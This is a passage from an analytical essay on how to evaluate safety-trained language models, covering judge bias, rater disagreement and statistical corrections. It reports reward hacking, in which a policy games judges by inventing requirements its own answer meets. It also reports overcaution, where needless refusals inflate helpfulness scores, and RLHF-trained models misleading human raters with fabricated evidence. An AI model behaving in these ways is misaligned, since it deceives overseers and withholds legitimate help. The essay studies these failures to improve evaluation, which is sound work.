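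The strategy also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing part of a newer version of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 compares each model's responses with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash. An 8-billion-parameter Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just behind OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). A 70-billion-parameter model built on Llama 3.1 scored 36.4%. The policy scored lower on the benchmark's hard prompts, mostly software and mathematics problems, but its 39.1% still beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet (27.4%).

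A second Llama policy, trained with a judge that compares pairs of responses, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts after a correction for length and formatting. Without the correction, it scored 99.2% and 97.2%. The policy invented requirements that its own response met and added them to the user's request, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as real.

The gold judge and GPT-4.1 are both OpenAI models from 2025. The study doesn't show whether a newer judge, or one from another developer, would have been misled. The policies trained from the other two chat models also did less well on Arena-Hard, so the strategy doesn't always work on a new judge.

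### Copying the evaluator's reasoning

The gold judge was not fully held out, because every training judge was trained on its scores, although it never rewarded a policy directly. The table compares some of the training judges. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha between each training judge and the gold judge on a fixed set of responses.

| Training judge | Learned the gold judge's reasoning? | Agreement with gold judge | Training and gold scores |
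|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | No | 0.88 | Separate |
| 14B, non-reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | No | 0.90 | Separate |
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | No | 0.85 | Separate |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | No | 0.86 | Separate |
| 4B, reasoning | Yes | 0.86 | Rise together |
| 8B, reasoning | Yes | 0.89 | Rise together |

The two 4-billion-parameter judges agreed with the gold judge almost equally often, but only the one that had learned the gold judge's reasoning produced policies whose gold-judge scores kept rising. A plausible explanation is that this judge had copied the gold judge's weaknesses along with its standards, so policies that exploited those weaknesses scored well with both. The copy has to be fairly good, though. Gold-judge scores still fell late in training for policies trained with a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge,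 and for some trained with judges that had learned from shorter reasoning.

Developers often try to improve a cheap training judge by having it imitate a stronger one, but the better the imitation, the less they can learn from using the stronger judge as a held-out evaluator.

### What a needless refusal does to a safety plot

Liu and colleagues used one overall score, so their experiment doesn't include a trade-off plot. But a needless refusal is nearly always harmless, and a judge that classifies the refusal as required may also rate it as helpful. The refusal could then improve a policy's position on both axes.

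Suppose a policy answers 1,000 harmless requests, and people rate 800 of the answers helpful and 20 harmful. It then learns to refuse 300 of the requests, whose original answers were helpful and harmful at the same rates as the rest. By human ratings, the share of helpful responses would fall from 80% to 56%, and the share of harmless ones would rise from 98% to 98.6%. If a judge agreed with people except that it rated every refusal helpful, its ratings would show helpfulness rising from 80% to 86%. The new policy would dominate the old one on a plot of the judge's ratings, although it had become much less useful.

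The share of refusals on prompts already known to be harmless would reveal this, provided the judge only labels whether each response is a refusal. A judge that must also decide whether the refusal was justified could be misled by the invented rule again.

Reading responses is the more general check, because the reader doesn't need to know in advance what to count. It also requires few responses when a strategy is common. If 5% of a policy's responses use a trick, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 1% use it, the same chance requires a sample of about 300. In this case the policy used the strategy so consistently that a handful would have been enough. The sudden rise in the gold score after hundreds of steps of slow change was also a good reason to read some responses.

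### Degrees of independence

"Held-out" covers evaluators with very different ties to the training scorer. The table lists them in rough order of increasing independence.

| Evaluator | What it may still share with the training scorer | Errors it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| The training scorer itself, on new prompts | Everything | Luck in the choice of prompts |
| A new scorer trained on the same labels | The labels, and often the base model | Chance errors from training |
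| A scorer with different labels but the same base model | What the base model learned before | Biases of one group of labellers |
| A judge from a different developer | Public training text and similar training methods | Quirks of one model family |
| Human raters | The labellers' instructions and biases | Errors common to language models |

A scorer can be independent of the training judges in one respect but closely tied to them in another. In the experiments above, the training judges came from Alibaba and the gold judge from OpenAI, so a paper could truthfully have said that its evaluator came from a different developer. But the scores and reasoning the judges shared mattered more than who developed them.

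A new scorer trained on the same kind of data as the training scorers may do little to reveal inflated scores. In the SafeDPO study, for example, Safe RLHF's lead was inflated, but near-copies of the training scorers did not show this. The evidence on scorers that share a base model or come from different developers is less direct, because most of it comes from comparing general-purpose language models on questions with known answers.

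Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with a third if models picked at random among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

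On the second leaderboard, a shared base architecture raised this agreement by 7.6 percentage points and a shared developer by 6.6, with other features such as accuracy held constant. This supports treating a scorer as less independent when it is built on the same base model, although the study didn't test reward models.

### Favouring a relative

Many developers now train models on responses written by a stronger model, then use that model or a closely related one as the judge. The resulting bias is called preference leakage. In *Preference Leakage* (2025), Li, Sun and colleagues measured it by training small "student" models on 30,000 responses from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3. They then compared two students at a time, using the models that had written their training data as judges.

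For each student, they took the win rate from its own teacher, subtracted the average of the two judges' win rates, and divided the result by that average. The leakage score is the mean over both students. Suppose GPT-4o gives its student a 60% win rate against Gemini's student, while Gemini gives that same student 40%. Each teacher then gives its own student a win rate 10 points above the 50% average, so the score is 20%. When the two judges' win rates average 50%, as they do here, the score equals the gap between them in percentage points.

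The table shows the results for students of GPT-4o and Gemini, averaged over two benchmarks.

| Relation between the judge and the writer of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself been trained on the judge's responses | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series (GPT-4 Turbo judging GPT-4o's student) | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series (GPT-3.5 Turbo judging it) | 2.8% |

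The bias shrinks as the relationship gets more distant, but it stays almost as large when the judge's preferences pass through an intermediate model. The 2.8% figure is harder to interpret because the judges in that test were older and weaker, and their random errors would lower the leakage score whether or not the judges were biased.

Some pairs showed almost no leakage. For students of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the score was −0.1% with one student model and 1.7% with another. The score only detects disagreement between the judges, so a value near zero doesn't prove that they were unbiased. The score would also be zero if both judges favoured GPT-4o's style to the same degree.

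The result most relevant to safety training may be that the score fell from 23.6% to 5.2% when the stronger models only chose between pairs of responses and the students learned from these choices through DPO. Training on a judge's preferences therefore seems to cause less leakage than training on text the judge wrote, at least with DPO. The study didn't test reinforcement learning, which gives a policy more opportunity to find responses that a judge rates highly.

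Much of the leakage seems to come from style. When another model rewrote the responses to remove their style but keep their content, the score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing formatting had a similar effect. The judges couldn't reliably recognise their own students' responses, so asking them to do so isn't a useful test for leakage. Leakage was also worse on subjective questions than on mathematics, which is a concern for both axes of a safety plot.

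### A different developer is not enough

A judge can favour a model that makes the same mistakes even if neither learned from the other. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured this with a statistic called CAPA. It has the same form as Cohen's kappa. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right on 64% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 1.3%, so they would agree 65.3% of the time. If they actually agree 75% of the time, then

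CAPA = (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) = 0.28

The full version also uses the probability that each model gives to every option.

The researchers had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own. The link remained after the researchers controlled for the models' true accuracy, with partial correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. This effect could also reverse a ranking. A large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

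Goel and colleagues acknowledge that these correlations don't establish a cause. But the mechanism is simple. A judge with no answer key marks a model's mistake as correct if it would make the same mistake. A safety judge might pass dangerous medical advice because it makes the same factual error about the drug as the policy.

Choosing the strongest available judge may make this worse. Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers. Kim, Garg and colleagues found the same in their leaderboard study. On the smaller leaderboard, two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 13.5 points more often than two average models. Sharing a developer added only 2.2 points. Some of the extra agreement between accurate models may come from faulty answer keys,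 since two good models could give the same correct answer and both be marked wrong.

Models from different developers can also be more closely related than they appear. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them.

More recent evidence from forecasting points the same way but is weaker than it looks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events. It defines error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Two forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors on this measure, because their errors would depend only on the outcomes. Part of the correlation therefore comes from the events being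 hard to predict.

Shared errors also limit what a panel of judges can add. Suppose three judges each misjudge 20% of responses. If their errors were independent, all three would be wrong on only 0.8% of responses. Now suppose one style of response, 10% of the total, fools all three, and their remaining errors are independent. Each judge is still wrong 20% of the time, but all three are now wrong on about 10% of responses. This is how the jailbreak judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* could agree almost unanimously and be mostly wrong. The panel that Mahmoud and colleagues used also calls for some caution, even though its judges came from three developers.

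Human raters are the only evaluators in the table that don't share a language model's training, though they may share the original labellers' biases.

### How fine-tuned judges age

An evaluator can also become less reliable when the models it scores change. Reward models, cost models and many specialised judges learn from responses by the models available at the time. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well such judges evaluate responses from newer and stronger models.

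They fine-tuned three models as judges, using three training methods, on responses from older and weaker models. Each judge had to pick the correct response from a pair with one right and one wrong. A verdict counted only if it was right in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. On olympiad-style mathematics, accuracy was 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points lower for responses from stronger models than from weaker ones. On multiple-choice questions from a wide range of subjects, the drop was 0.1 to 1.8 points.

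Ageing does not explain all of this drop. Without fine-tuning, the same three models also did 2.7 to 4.7 points worse when judging the stronger models' mathematics. The average drop was about 3.5 points with or without fine-tuning, so stronger models' responses may be harder to judge, perhaps because the wrong ones are more convincing.

Retraining gives better evidence because it changes the judge's training data while keeping the test the same. In every case, judges trained on the stronger models' responses did better on those responses than judges trained on the weaker models' responses. The gains ranged from 0.3 to 7.6 points in mathematics and from 1.3 to 4.4 points on the multiple-choice questions. The largest gain took an 8-billion-parameter judge from 53.3% to 60.9%. In mathematics, the average gain was about 4 points, and the same judges lost only about 1 point on the weaker models'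 responses.

These tasks have checkable answers, so the effect may differ in size for harm or helpfulness. The problem is still relevant to safety plots because papers keep using old scorers. The public Safe RLHF models were trained on responses by Alpaca-7B and its successors, and researchers were still using these scorers for both axes in 2026. Singh and colleagues' results suggest that collecting new labels for current policies would help more than relying on the old ones. A developer who retrains a scorer should also use it to rescore the older policies.

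## How reliable are the human ratings themselves?

Researchers check automatic scorers against human ratings, but raters disagree with one another and sometimes miss errors. When a scorer and the raters disagree, either could be wrong.

### What two-thirds agreement allows

When Dai and colleagues asked the Safe RLHF crowdworkers about helpfulness and safety separately, the workers agreed with one another 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. When they asked for one overall preference instead, agreement fell to 61.65%, likely because each worker then had to weigh harm against helpfulness, and they weighed them differently.

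Agreement this low limits how well even a perfect judge can score. Suppose every pair of responses has a right answer, and each worker finds it with probability p, independently of the others. Two workers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

For an agreement of 66.53%, p is about 0.79, so a judge that was always right would match a single worker's label only 79% of the time. The same calculation gives a ceiling of 81% for helpfulness and 74% for the overall preference.

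The ceiling rises if each reference label is the majority vote of several workers. The table uses p = 0.79.

| Workers behind each label | Agreement of a perfect judge | Agreement of a judge that is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 73% |
| 3 | 88% | 81% |
| 5 | 93% | 85% |

The same judge can therefore look 12 points better in one study than in another just because more people labelled each response.

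These ceilings are optimistic, because people may find some pairs much harder than others. If workers all gave the same answer on a third of the pairs and chose at random on the rest, two workers would agree about 67% of the time, and no judge could match a single worker more often than that. The true ceiling for safety is probably between 67% and 79%.

The first-round Safe RLHF models ranked 78.13% of helpfulness pairs and 74.47% of harm pairs correctly, so they matched the labels more often than the workers matched one another. This doesn't mean the models are better judges than people, because a model trained on thousands of labels learns the common view, while each worker's label also reflects that worker's own mistakes. If single workers supplied the test labels, the reward model was already within three percentage points of the highest accuracy it could reach, so the test could have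 shown little further improvement.

Dai and colleagues also inspected 10% of the labels. They approved at least 90% when workers had answered separate questions, but under 80% when workers had given one overall preference. Approval is higher than agreement partly because a reader might accept either choice in a close pair. For the same reason, a study that asks people whether a judge's verdict is acceptable may overstate how often they would have reached that verdict themselves.

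### Errors that more raters won't remove

Majority votes help only if the raters' errors are unrelated. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many ratings don't express a settled opinion. People often answer questions about things they have no view on, and may base their answers on cues in the question.

In two preference datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistent ratings were skewed in a particular direction. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts and shifted mean ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Removing raters at random would also flip some close votes, but it shouldn't shift the mean much. Recruiting more people who answer in the same way would make the estimate more precise without correcting the skew. They conclude that researchers should check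 whether ratings reflect real preferences before deciding how to combine them.

### Differences between groups of raters

Some disagreement among raters is sincere. To study it, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected an unusually large number of safety ratings per conversation in *DICES Dataset*. In one part of the dataset, 123 people in the United States each rated the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor-quality work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems, and a single "yes" counted as an unsafe rating for that conversation.

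The majority of these raters disagreed with in-house safety experts on 34% of the conversations. The experts considered 30% of the conversations unsafe that the majority considered safe, and the reverse was true for 4%. The harmless ratio would therefore be about 26 percentage points higher if it were based on the majority's labels instead of the experts'. Part of the gap may come from the majority rule, which counts a conversation as safe even if 45 of the 104 raters consider it unsafe.

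To estimate how much depends on who the raters are, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, looked for safety datasets that record both the raters' demographics and their countries. Their search of major conferences alone yielded 1,062 candidate papers, but only eight datasets qualified. For each, they fitted a model of the form

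rating = overall average + rater's strictness + item's severity + error

They then measured how much of the variation in strictness they could explain by adding facts about the raters. Age, gender and ethnicity together explained about 5% on average. So did cultural zone, a grouping of countries based mainly on the World Values Survey, though its figure ranged from 0.4% in one dataset to 18.4% in another. In six of the eight datasets, cultural zone improved the predictions even after the researchers accounted for demographics.

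Group differences are real but usually small compared with differences between individuals. Two people from the same country may disagree about harm almost as much as two people from different countries. This is a good reason to have the same raters judge every policy on a plot. Otherwise, one policy may look more harmful only because its raters were stricter.

A small average effect can hide large differences on particular topics. Saakyan and colleagues sorted countries into four groups by whether their values are more secular or traditional, and more focused on survival or self-expression. All five raters from traditional, self-expression countries called an angry comment about the Roman Catholic Church harmful, but none of the eight from secular, self-expression countries did. In most of the datasets, roughly 10% of items were unsafe according to exactly one group.

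Some of that 10% is probably due to chance. The method accepts as few as three raters per group, and it flags an item if two of three raters in one group call it unsafe and none of three in another do. If every rater in both groups had the same 30% chance of calling an item unsafe, the method would still flag it about 17% of the time. With a stricter threshold, the share of flagged items fell to about 3%. The 10% and 3% are shares of all items, although the paper's conclusion describes the 10% as a share of unsafe items.

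Language models couldn't reliably replace the missing raters. Saakyan and colleagues tested how well four models, two of them fine-tuned for the task, predicted each group's verdicts. On the dataset with verdicts from all four groups, none consistently did better than labeling everything unsafe.

### What an averaged harm score can hide

Aroyo and colleagues argue that safety has no single ground truth and that datasets should keep the full spread of ratings. But a developer usually has to choose one policy to release, and so has to combine the ratings somehow. Averaging them is reasonable when raters apply the same written standard and disagree mainly because of mistakes. It's harder to defend when raters understand the standard equally well but hold different values, because the result then depends on who was recruited.

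In this invented example, two groups of raters judge two policies.

| Policy (invented) | Harmful, group 1 | Harmful, group 2 | Average, 80% of raters from group 1 | Average, equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% | 10.0% | 10% |
| B | 2% | 30% | 7.6% | 16% |

B looks safer with the first pool of raters and A looks safer with the second, although no individual rater's judgments have changed. If B is also more helpful, it dominates A on the first plot, but both policies are on the frontier on the second. Publishing each group's harm rate next to the average would reveal this. Saakyan and colleagues found small effects of rater group, which suggests that such reversals are uncommon on a broad set of prompts. They are more likely on prompts about subjects such as religion or sexuality.

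### When raters agree on a wrong answer

High agreement doesn't prove that raters are right. When people checked computer programs in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), different people's ratings correlated at 0.63 with each other but only at 0.49 with whether the programs worked. The raters evidently shared some errors, which a policy can learn to exploit.

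Wen and colleagues tested this with two small models of 7 billion parameters each. One answered two-option questions about long passages and argued for its choices, and the other wrote programs. They trained the question-answering model in two separate runs, one against a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes and one against a reward model based on people's evaluations of such arguments. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

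The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. For each task, they sampled 250 questions and had people judge answers from before and after training without saying which was which. Readers had three minutes per answer and programmers had ten. The last two columns show how often people accepted a wrong answer on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

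| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, evaluations of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three runs, so most of the rise in approval didn't reflect better answers. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and some of its faulty programs passed every test the raters thought to run. The raters spent at least as long on the trained models' answers, so reduced effort doesn't explain the result.

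A later re-examination casts doubt on how often ordinary training would have this effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reviewed the code and reran one of the three experiments. They found that the training code had cut the passages, which average about 5,000 tokens (word pieces), to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer from the remaining text. The reward model received none of the passage. The policy therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, but it could still earn reward for answers that sounded correct.

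Chandna and colleagues gave both the policy and the reward model the full passages, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the other changes but again shortened the policy's passages and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the passage accounts for much of the improvement. The original study's first author told them that withholding the passage from the reward model was deliberate, because human judges in earlier research hadn't seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help, and that the original paper doesn't mention the restriction.

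The criticism seems right about the training, at least for the question-answering experiments. The programming experiment also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but nobody has rerun it with that fixed. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study either. The original human study's result still matters for anyone using human ratings, because people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, whatever made those models persuasive. It is good evidence that a policy can inflate its human ratings, but only weak evidence about how often well-run training causes this.

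*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, while empty rhetoric, unverified claims and other misleading language became more common on a marketplace benchmark. Satisfaction ratings don't measure belief, so this result doesn't show that anyone was deceived. However, the model would appear to have improved on a helpfulness axis based on satisfaction.

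### When experts and better tools help

Better-equipped raters help most when a question has an answer they can check. In the study by Wen and colleagues, three to five people with no time limit provided the correct answers about the passages. The programming benchmark averaged 34 tests per problem, whereas people in the pilot study wrote about 2.4 simple ones. Being able to run code wasn't enough, because the faulty programs tended to fail on cases the raters didn't try. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the raters' time or skill, so their results don't show how much a longer time limit would have helped.

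Ordinary raters may need an expert to tell whether a drug dose is dangerous or whether instructions for a weapon would work, but they can usually recognise a refusal themselves. Experts can also apply a detailed policy more consistently, which may explain some of the extra unsafe labels in DICES, where the experts were people who write rater guidelines.

Expertise is less useful when people disagree about values. A safety expert can say whether an insult to a church breaks a company's rules, but has no special authority to say how offensive it is to believers. A safety axis based on expert labels may therefore mostly measure compliance with the company's rules.

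### How far apart two human-rated points must be

Even perfect raters see only a sample of a policy's responses. In the SafeDPO study, people judged 200 responses from each policy, and the share they called safe was 0.943 for SafeDPO and 0.932 for Safe RLHF. If the responses are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.943 × 0.057 / 200 + 0.932 × 0.068 / 200) ≈ 0.024

The difference is 0.011, less than half a standard error. An approximate 95% confidence interval runs from −0.036 to 0.058, so the data are compatible with either policy being safer. At these rates, a difference of 0.011 would reach two standard errors only with about 3,900 responses per policy.

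The responses weren't fully independent, because Kim and colleagues generated two for each of 100 questions. If both responses to a question always received the same label, each policy would in effect have only 100 responses, and the standard error would be 0.034. But both policies answered the same questions, so comparing them question by question might give a more precise result.

A share of 0.943 would be 188.6 responses out of 200, so the published figures are probably averages over five annotators' labels. Treating these labels as 1,000 separate observations would reduce the standard error to 0.011, but it would overstate the sample size, because five labels for one response give little information about the policy's other responses. Even with the smaller error, the difference would be only about one standard error.

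The helpfulness results are much clearer. Annotators rated 86.8% of the supervised baseline's responses helpful, compared with 49.9% of SafeDPO's. The difference is 37 percentage points, with a standard error of about 4.3 points, or 6.0 if each policy had only 100 effective responses. The gap is at least six standard errors, so sampling error can't explain it. Random annotator mistakes can't either, since they would shrink the gap.

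## How can a small set of human labels correct a model-scored plot?

People can usually rate only a few hundred responses per policy. That was too few to distinguish SafeDPO from Safe RLHF on safety. A model judge can score 10,000 responses cheaply, but scoring more of them doesn't reduce its bias. In several statistical methods, people label a small random sample of the responses the judge has scored, and the developer uses the differences between the human labels and the judge's scores to correct the judge's total.

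### Correcting a harm rate

Two numbers describe the errors of a judge that calls each response harmful or harmless. Sensitivity, another name for recall, is the share of harmful responses that it flags. Specificity is the share of harmless responses that it passes. If h is the true share of harmful responses, then

flagged rate = h × sensitivity + (1 − h) × (1 − specificity)

The first term counts the harm that the judge catches and the second counts its false alarms. Solving for h gives

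h = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for using an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges.

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a developer measures a judge's sensitivity and specificity on responses from before safety training, then uses the judge on responses from both before and after the training.

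| Responses | Flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 41.2% |
| After training, old error rates | 5% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0% |
| After training, newly measured error rates | 5% | 0.40 | 0.99 | 10.3% |

With the old error rates, the corrected harm rate is zero, because a judge with a specificity of 0.95 would flag 5% of responses even if all were harmless. But if the new policy apologises more and the judge misses more of its harmful responses, the same 5% flag rate means about one response in ten is harmful. The developer therefore has to measure the error rates separately for each policy on the plot, using responses from the finished policy.

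*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly the assumption of shared error rates can fail on real data. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions with known answers, and Mistral Large judged whether they were right. Fiedler summarises the judge's quality by Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so a perfect judge scores 1 and one that can't tell right from wrong scores 0. J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's.

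Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero. The correction increased the error because it divides by J, which turns a small mismatch in the error rates into a large error in the result. Measuring the rates separately for each model gave an interval that included zero, but it ran from −64 to +53 points.

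A shared correction can be wrong even when J looks similar for both models. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and their difference in J could have been due to chance. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, again with an interval that excluded zero.

### Correcting a mean score

Many plots use mean scores, for which sensitivity and specificity aren't defined. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a method that works for any kind of score. The developer averages the judge's scores over many responses, then adds the average amount by which people scored higher or lower than the judge on a labelled sample:

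corrected mean = mean judge score on N responses + mean of (human score − judge score) on n labelled responses

If the judge scores everything 0.2 too high, the second term is about −0.2 and cancels the error. The developer doesn't need to know why the judge is wrong. When the labelled responses are separate from the other N, the variance of the result is

variance of judge scores / N + variance of (human − judge) / n

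The first part is tiny if N is large. The second is small if the judge's errors are nearly constant, even if they are large. Suppose human and judge scores each have a variance of 0.09, and their difference has a variance of 0.04. With 200 human labels and no judge, the standard error is √(0.09/200), or 0.021. Adding 10,000 judged responses lowers it to √(0.04/200 + 0.09/10,000), or 0.014. Without the judge, it would take about 430 human labels to reach that.

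A poor judge can make the estimate worse. If the judge's scores in this example were unrelated to people's, the difference would have a variance of 0.18 and the standard error would rise to 0.030. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the judge a weight λ:

corrected mean = mean human score on the labelled sample + λ × (mean judge score on the N responses − mean judge score on the labelled sample)

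At λ = 1 this is the original method, and at λ = 0 it uses only the human labels. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes, the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, so the developer can choose the weight that gives the smallest variance. In the example with the useful judge, the best weight is about 0.76, and the 200 labels give an estimate as precise as about 490 labels would without the judge.

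### Which correction to use for harm

Prediction-powered inference also works for a harm rate, which is the mean of scores that are 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The table compares the methods on the invented policies from the start of this section, assuming 500 randomly chosen labels and 10,000 judged responses for each policy.

| Method | Standard error before training (41.2% harmful) | Standard error after training (10.3% harmful) |
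|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 2.2 points | 1.4 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 1.5 points | 2.2 points |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 1.3 points | 1.2 points |
| Prediction-powered, best λ | 1.2 points | 1.2 points |

After training, the sensitivity formula gives a worse estimate than the human labels alone. It uses the labels only to learn the judge's error rates and discards their direct evidence of how many of the 500 responses were harmful. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has smaller variance than the sensitivity formula in large samples. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena and found none accurate enough for the formula to beat the same number of human labels used alone. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough.

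The sensitivity formula's one advantage is that it remains valid if harm is more common in the labelled set than in the responses being scored, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. Lee and colleagues therefore choose how many harmful and harmless examples to label. For the policy after training, about 180 harmful and 320 harmless examples would be close to the best split of 500 and reduce the standard error from 2.2 points to 1.7.

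But finding 180 harmful responses from that policy by random sampling would take about 1,750 labels, so in practice the extra harmful examples would have to come from other policies or harder prompts, where the judge's error rates may differ. For a safety plot, prediction-powered inference with labels from each policy seems the better default. Sensitivity and specificity are still worth reporting because they show what kind of mistake the judge makes.

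### Why the judge may save only half the labels

The value of a judge's scores depends on how closely they correlate with human labels. If ρ is the correlation, then even with unlimited judged responses, n labels are worth at most

n / (1 − ρ²)

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the same relationship as a planning rule. If a judge explains half the variation in human scores, using it roughly halves the number of human labels needed.

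Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, consider a judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts. They prove that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time but no more often than the policy behaves correctly. On a harm axis, the second condition means that the judge makes mistakes at least as often as the policy gives harmful responses. When both conditions hold, no unbiased method can make the human labels worth more than twice their number.

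Suppose 50 of 1,000 responses are harmful and the judge makes 50 mistakes. At best, it flags all 50 harmful responses and 50 harmless ones, so half its flags are wrong. The human labels are then worth 1.9 times as many labels used alone. If the judge instead misses 25 harmful responses and wrongly flags 25 harmless ones, they are worth only 1.3 times as many.

High agreement doesn't avoid this limit. The judge in the earlier example agreed with people on 96% of responses but caught only 20 of the 50 harmful ones, so it would also make each human label worth about 1.3 labels. Safety training makes this worse, because if the judge's error rates stay the same, its mistakes will eventually outnumber the policy's harmful responses.

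Dorner and colleagues found that using a model as a judge mostly reduced the number of human labels needed by less than a factor of two. With GPT-4 judging chatbot answers on MT-Bench, the factor came close to two for some models but never reached it. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, it exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts raised the factor somewhat, to slightly above two for one other model.

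The limit doesn't apply to every judge. In the mean-score example, ρ² is about 0.60, so the labels were worth more than twice their number. Checking a response can also be much easier than writing a good one, for example when the judge only has to recognise plain refusals.

### Auditing instead of correcting

A plot with eight policies and 500 labels for each would need 4,000 labels, and possibly as many again for the second axis. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) proposes a procedure that needs fewer labels. The developer learns how to convert judge scores into reference scores on one policy, then labels a small sample from every other policy and tests whether the average remaining error is zero. If it isn't, the developer recalibrates for that policy or doesn't report its absolute score.

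An experiment tested this conversion on 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts and five policies. The conversion worked for three of the other four policies. It failed for the fourth, which had been deliberately made unhelpful and whose scores were off by 0.31. GPT-5 supplied the reference scores, so the experiment tests the statistical method but not agreement with human judgments.

An error of 0.31 is easy to detect, but smaller errors also matter for policies near a frontier, and they are harder to detect. If the remaining errors have a variance of 0.04, as in the earlier example, an audit with 50 labels has a standard error of 0.028 and would usually miss a shift of 0.05. So a policy that passes a small audit may still be in the wrong place on the plot.

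Another way to reuse labels is to measure error rates for each type of response. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) estimates a judge's error rates together with the quantity of interest, and one version of the method lets those rates vary by type of output. If a judge missed harm more often in apologetic responses, but at the same rate in all of them, this version could account for some policies apologising more than others. It would fail if training had taught one policy a kind of apology that made the judge miss harm even more often.

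### Labels from flagged responses only

Developers who have people check only the responses that the judge flagged, where they expect to find harm, will miss the harmful responses that it didn't flag. For the policy after training, 1,026 of 10,000 responses are harmful. The judge flags 500 responses, including 410 of the harmful ones, and misses the other 616.

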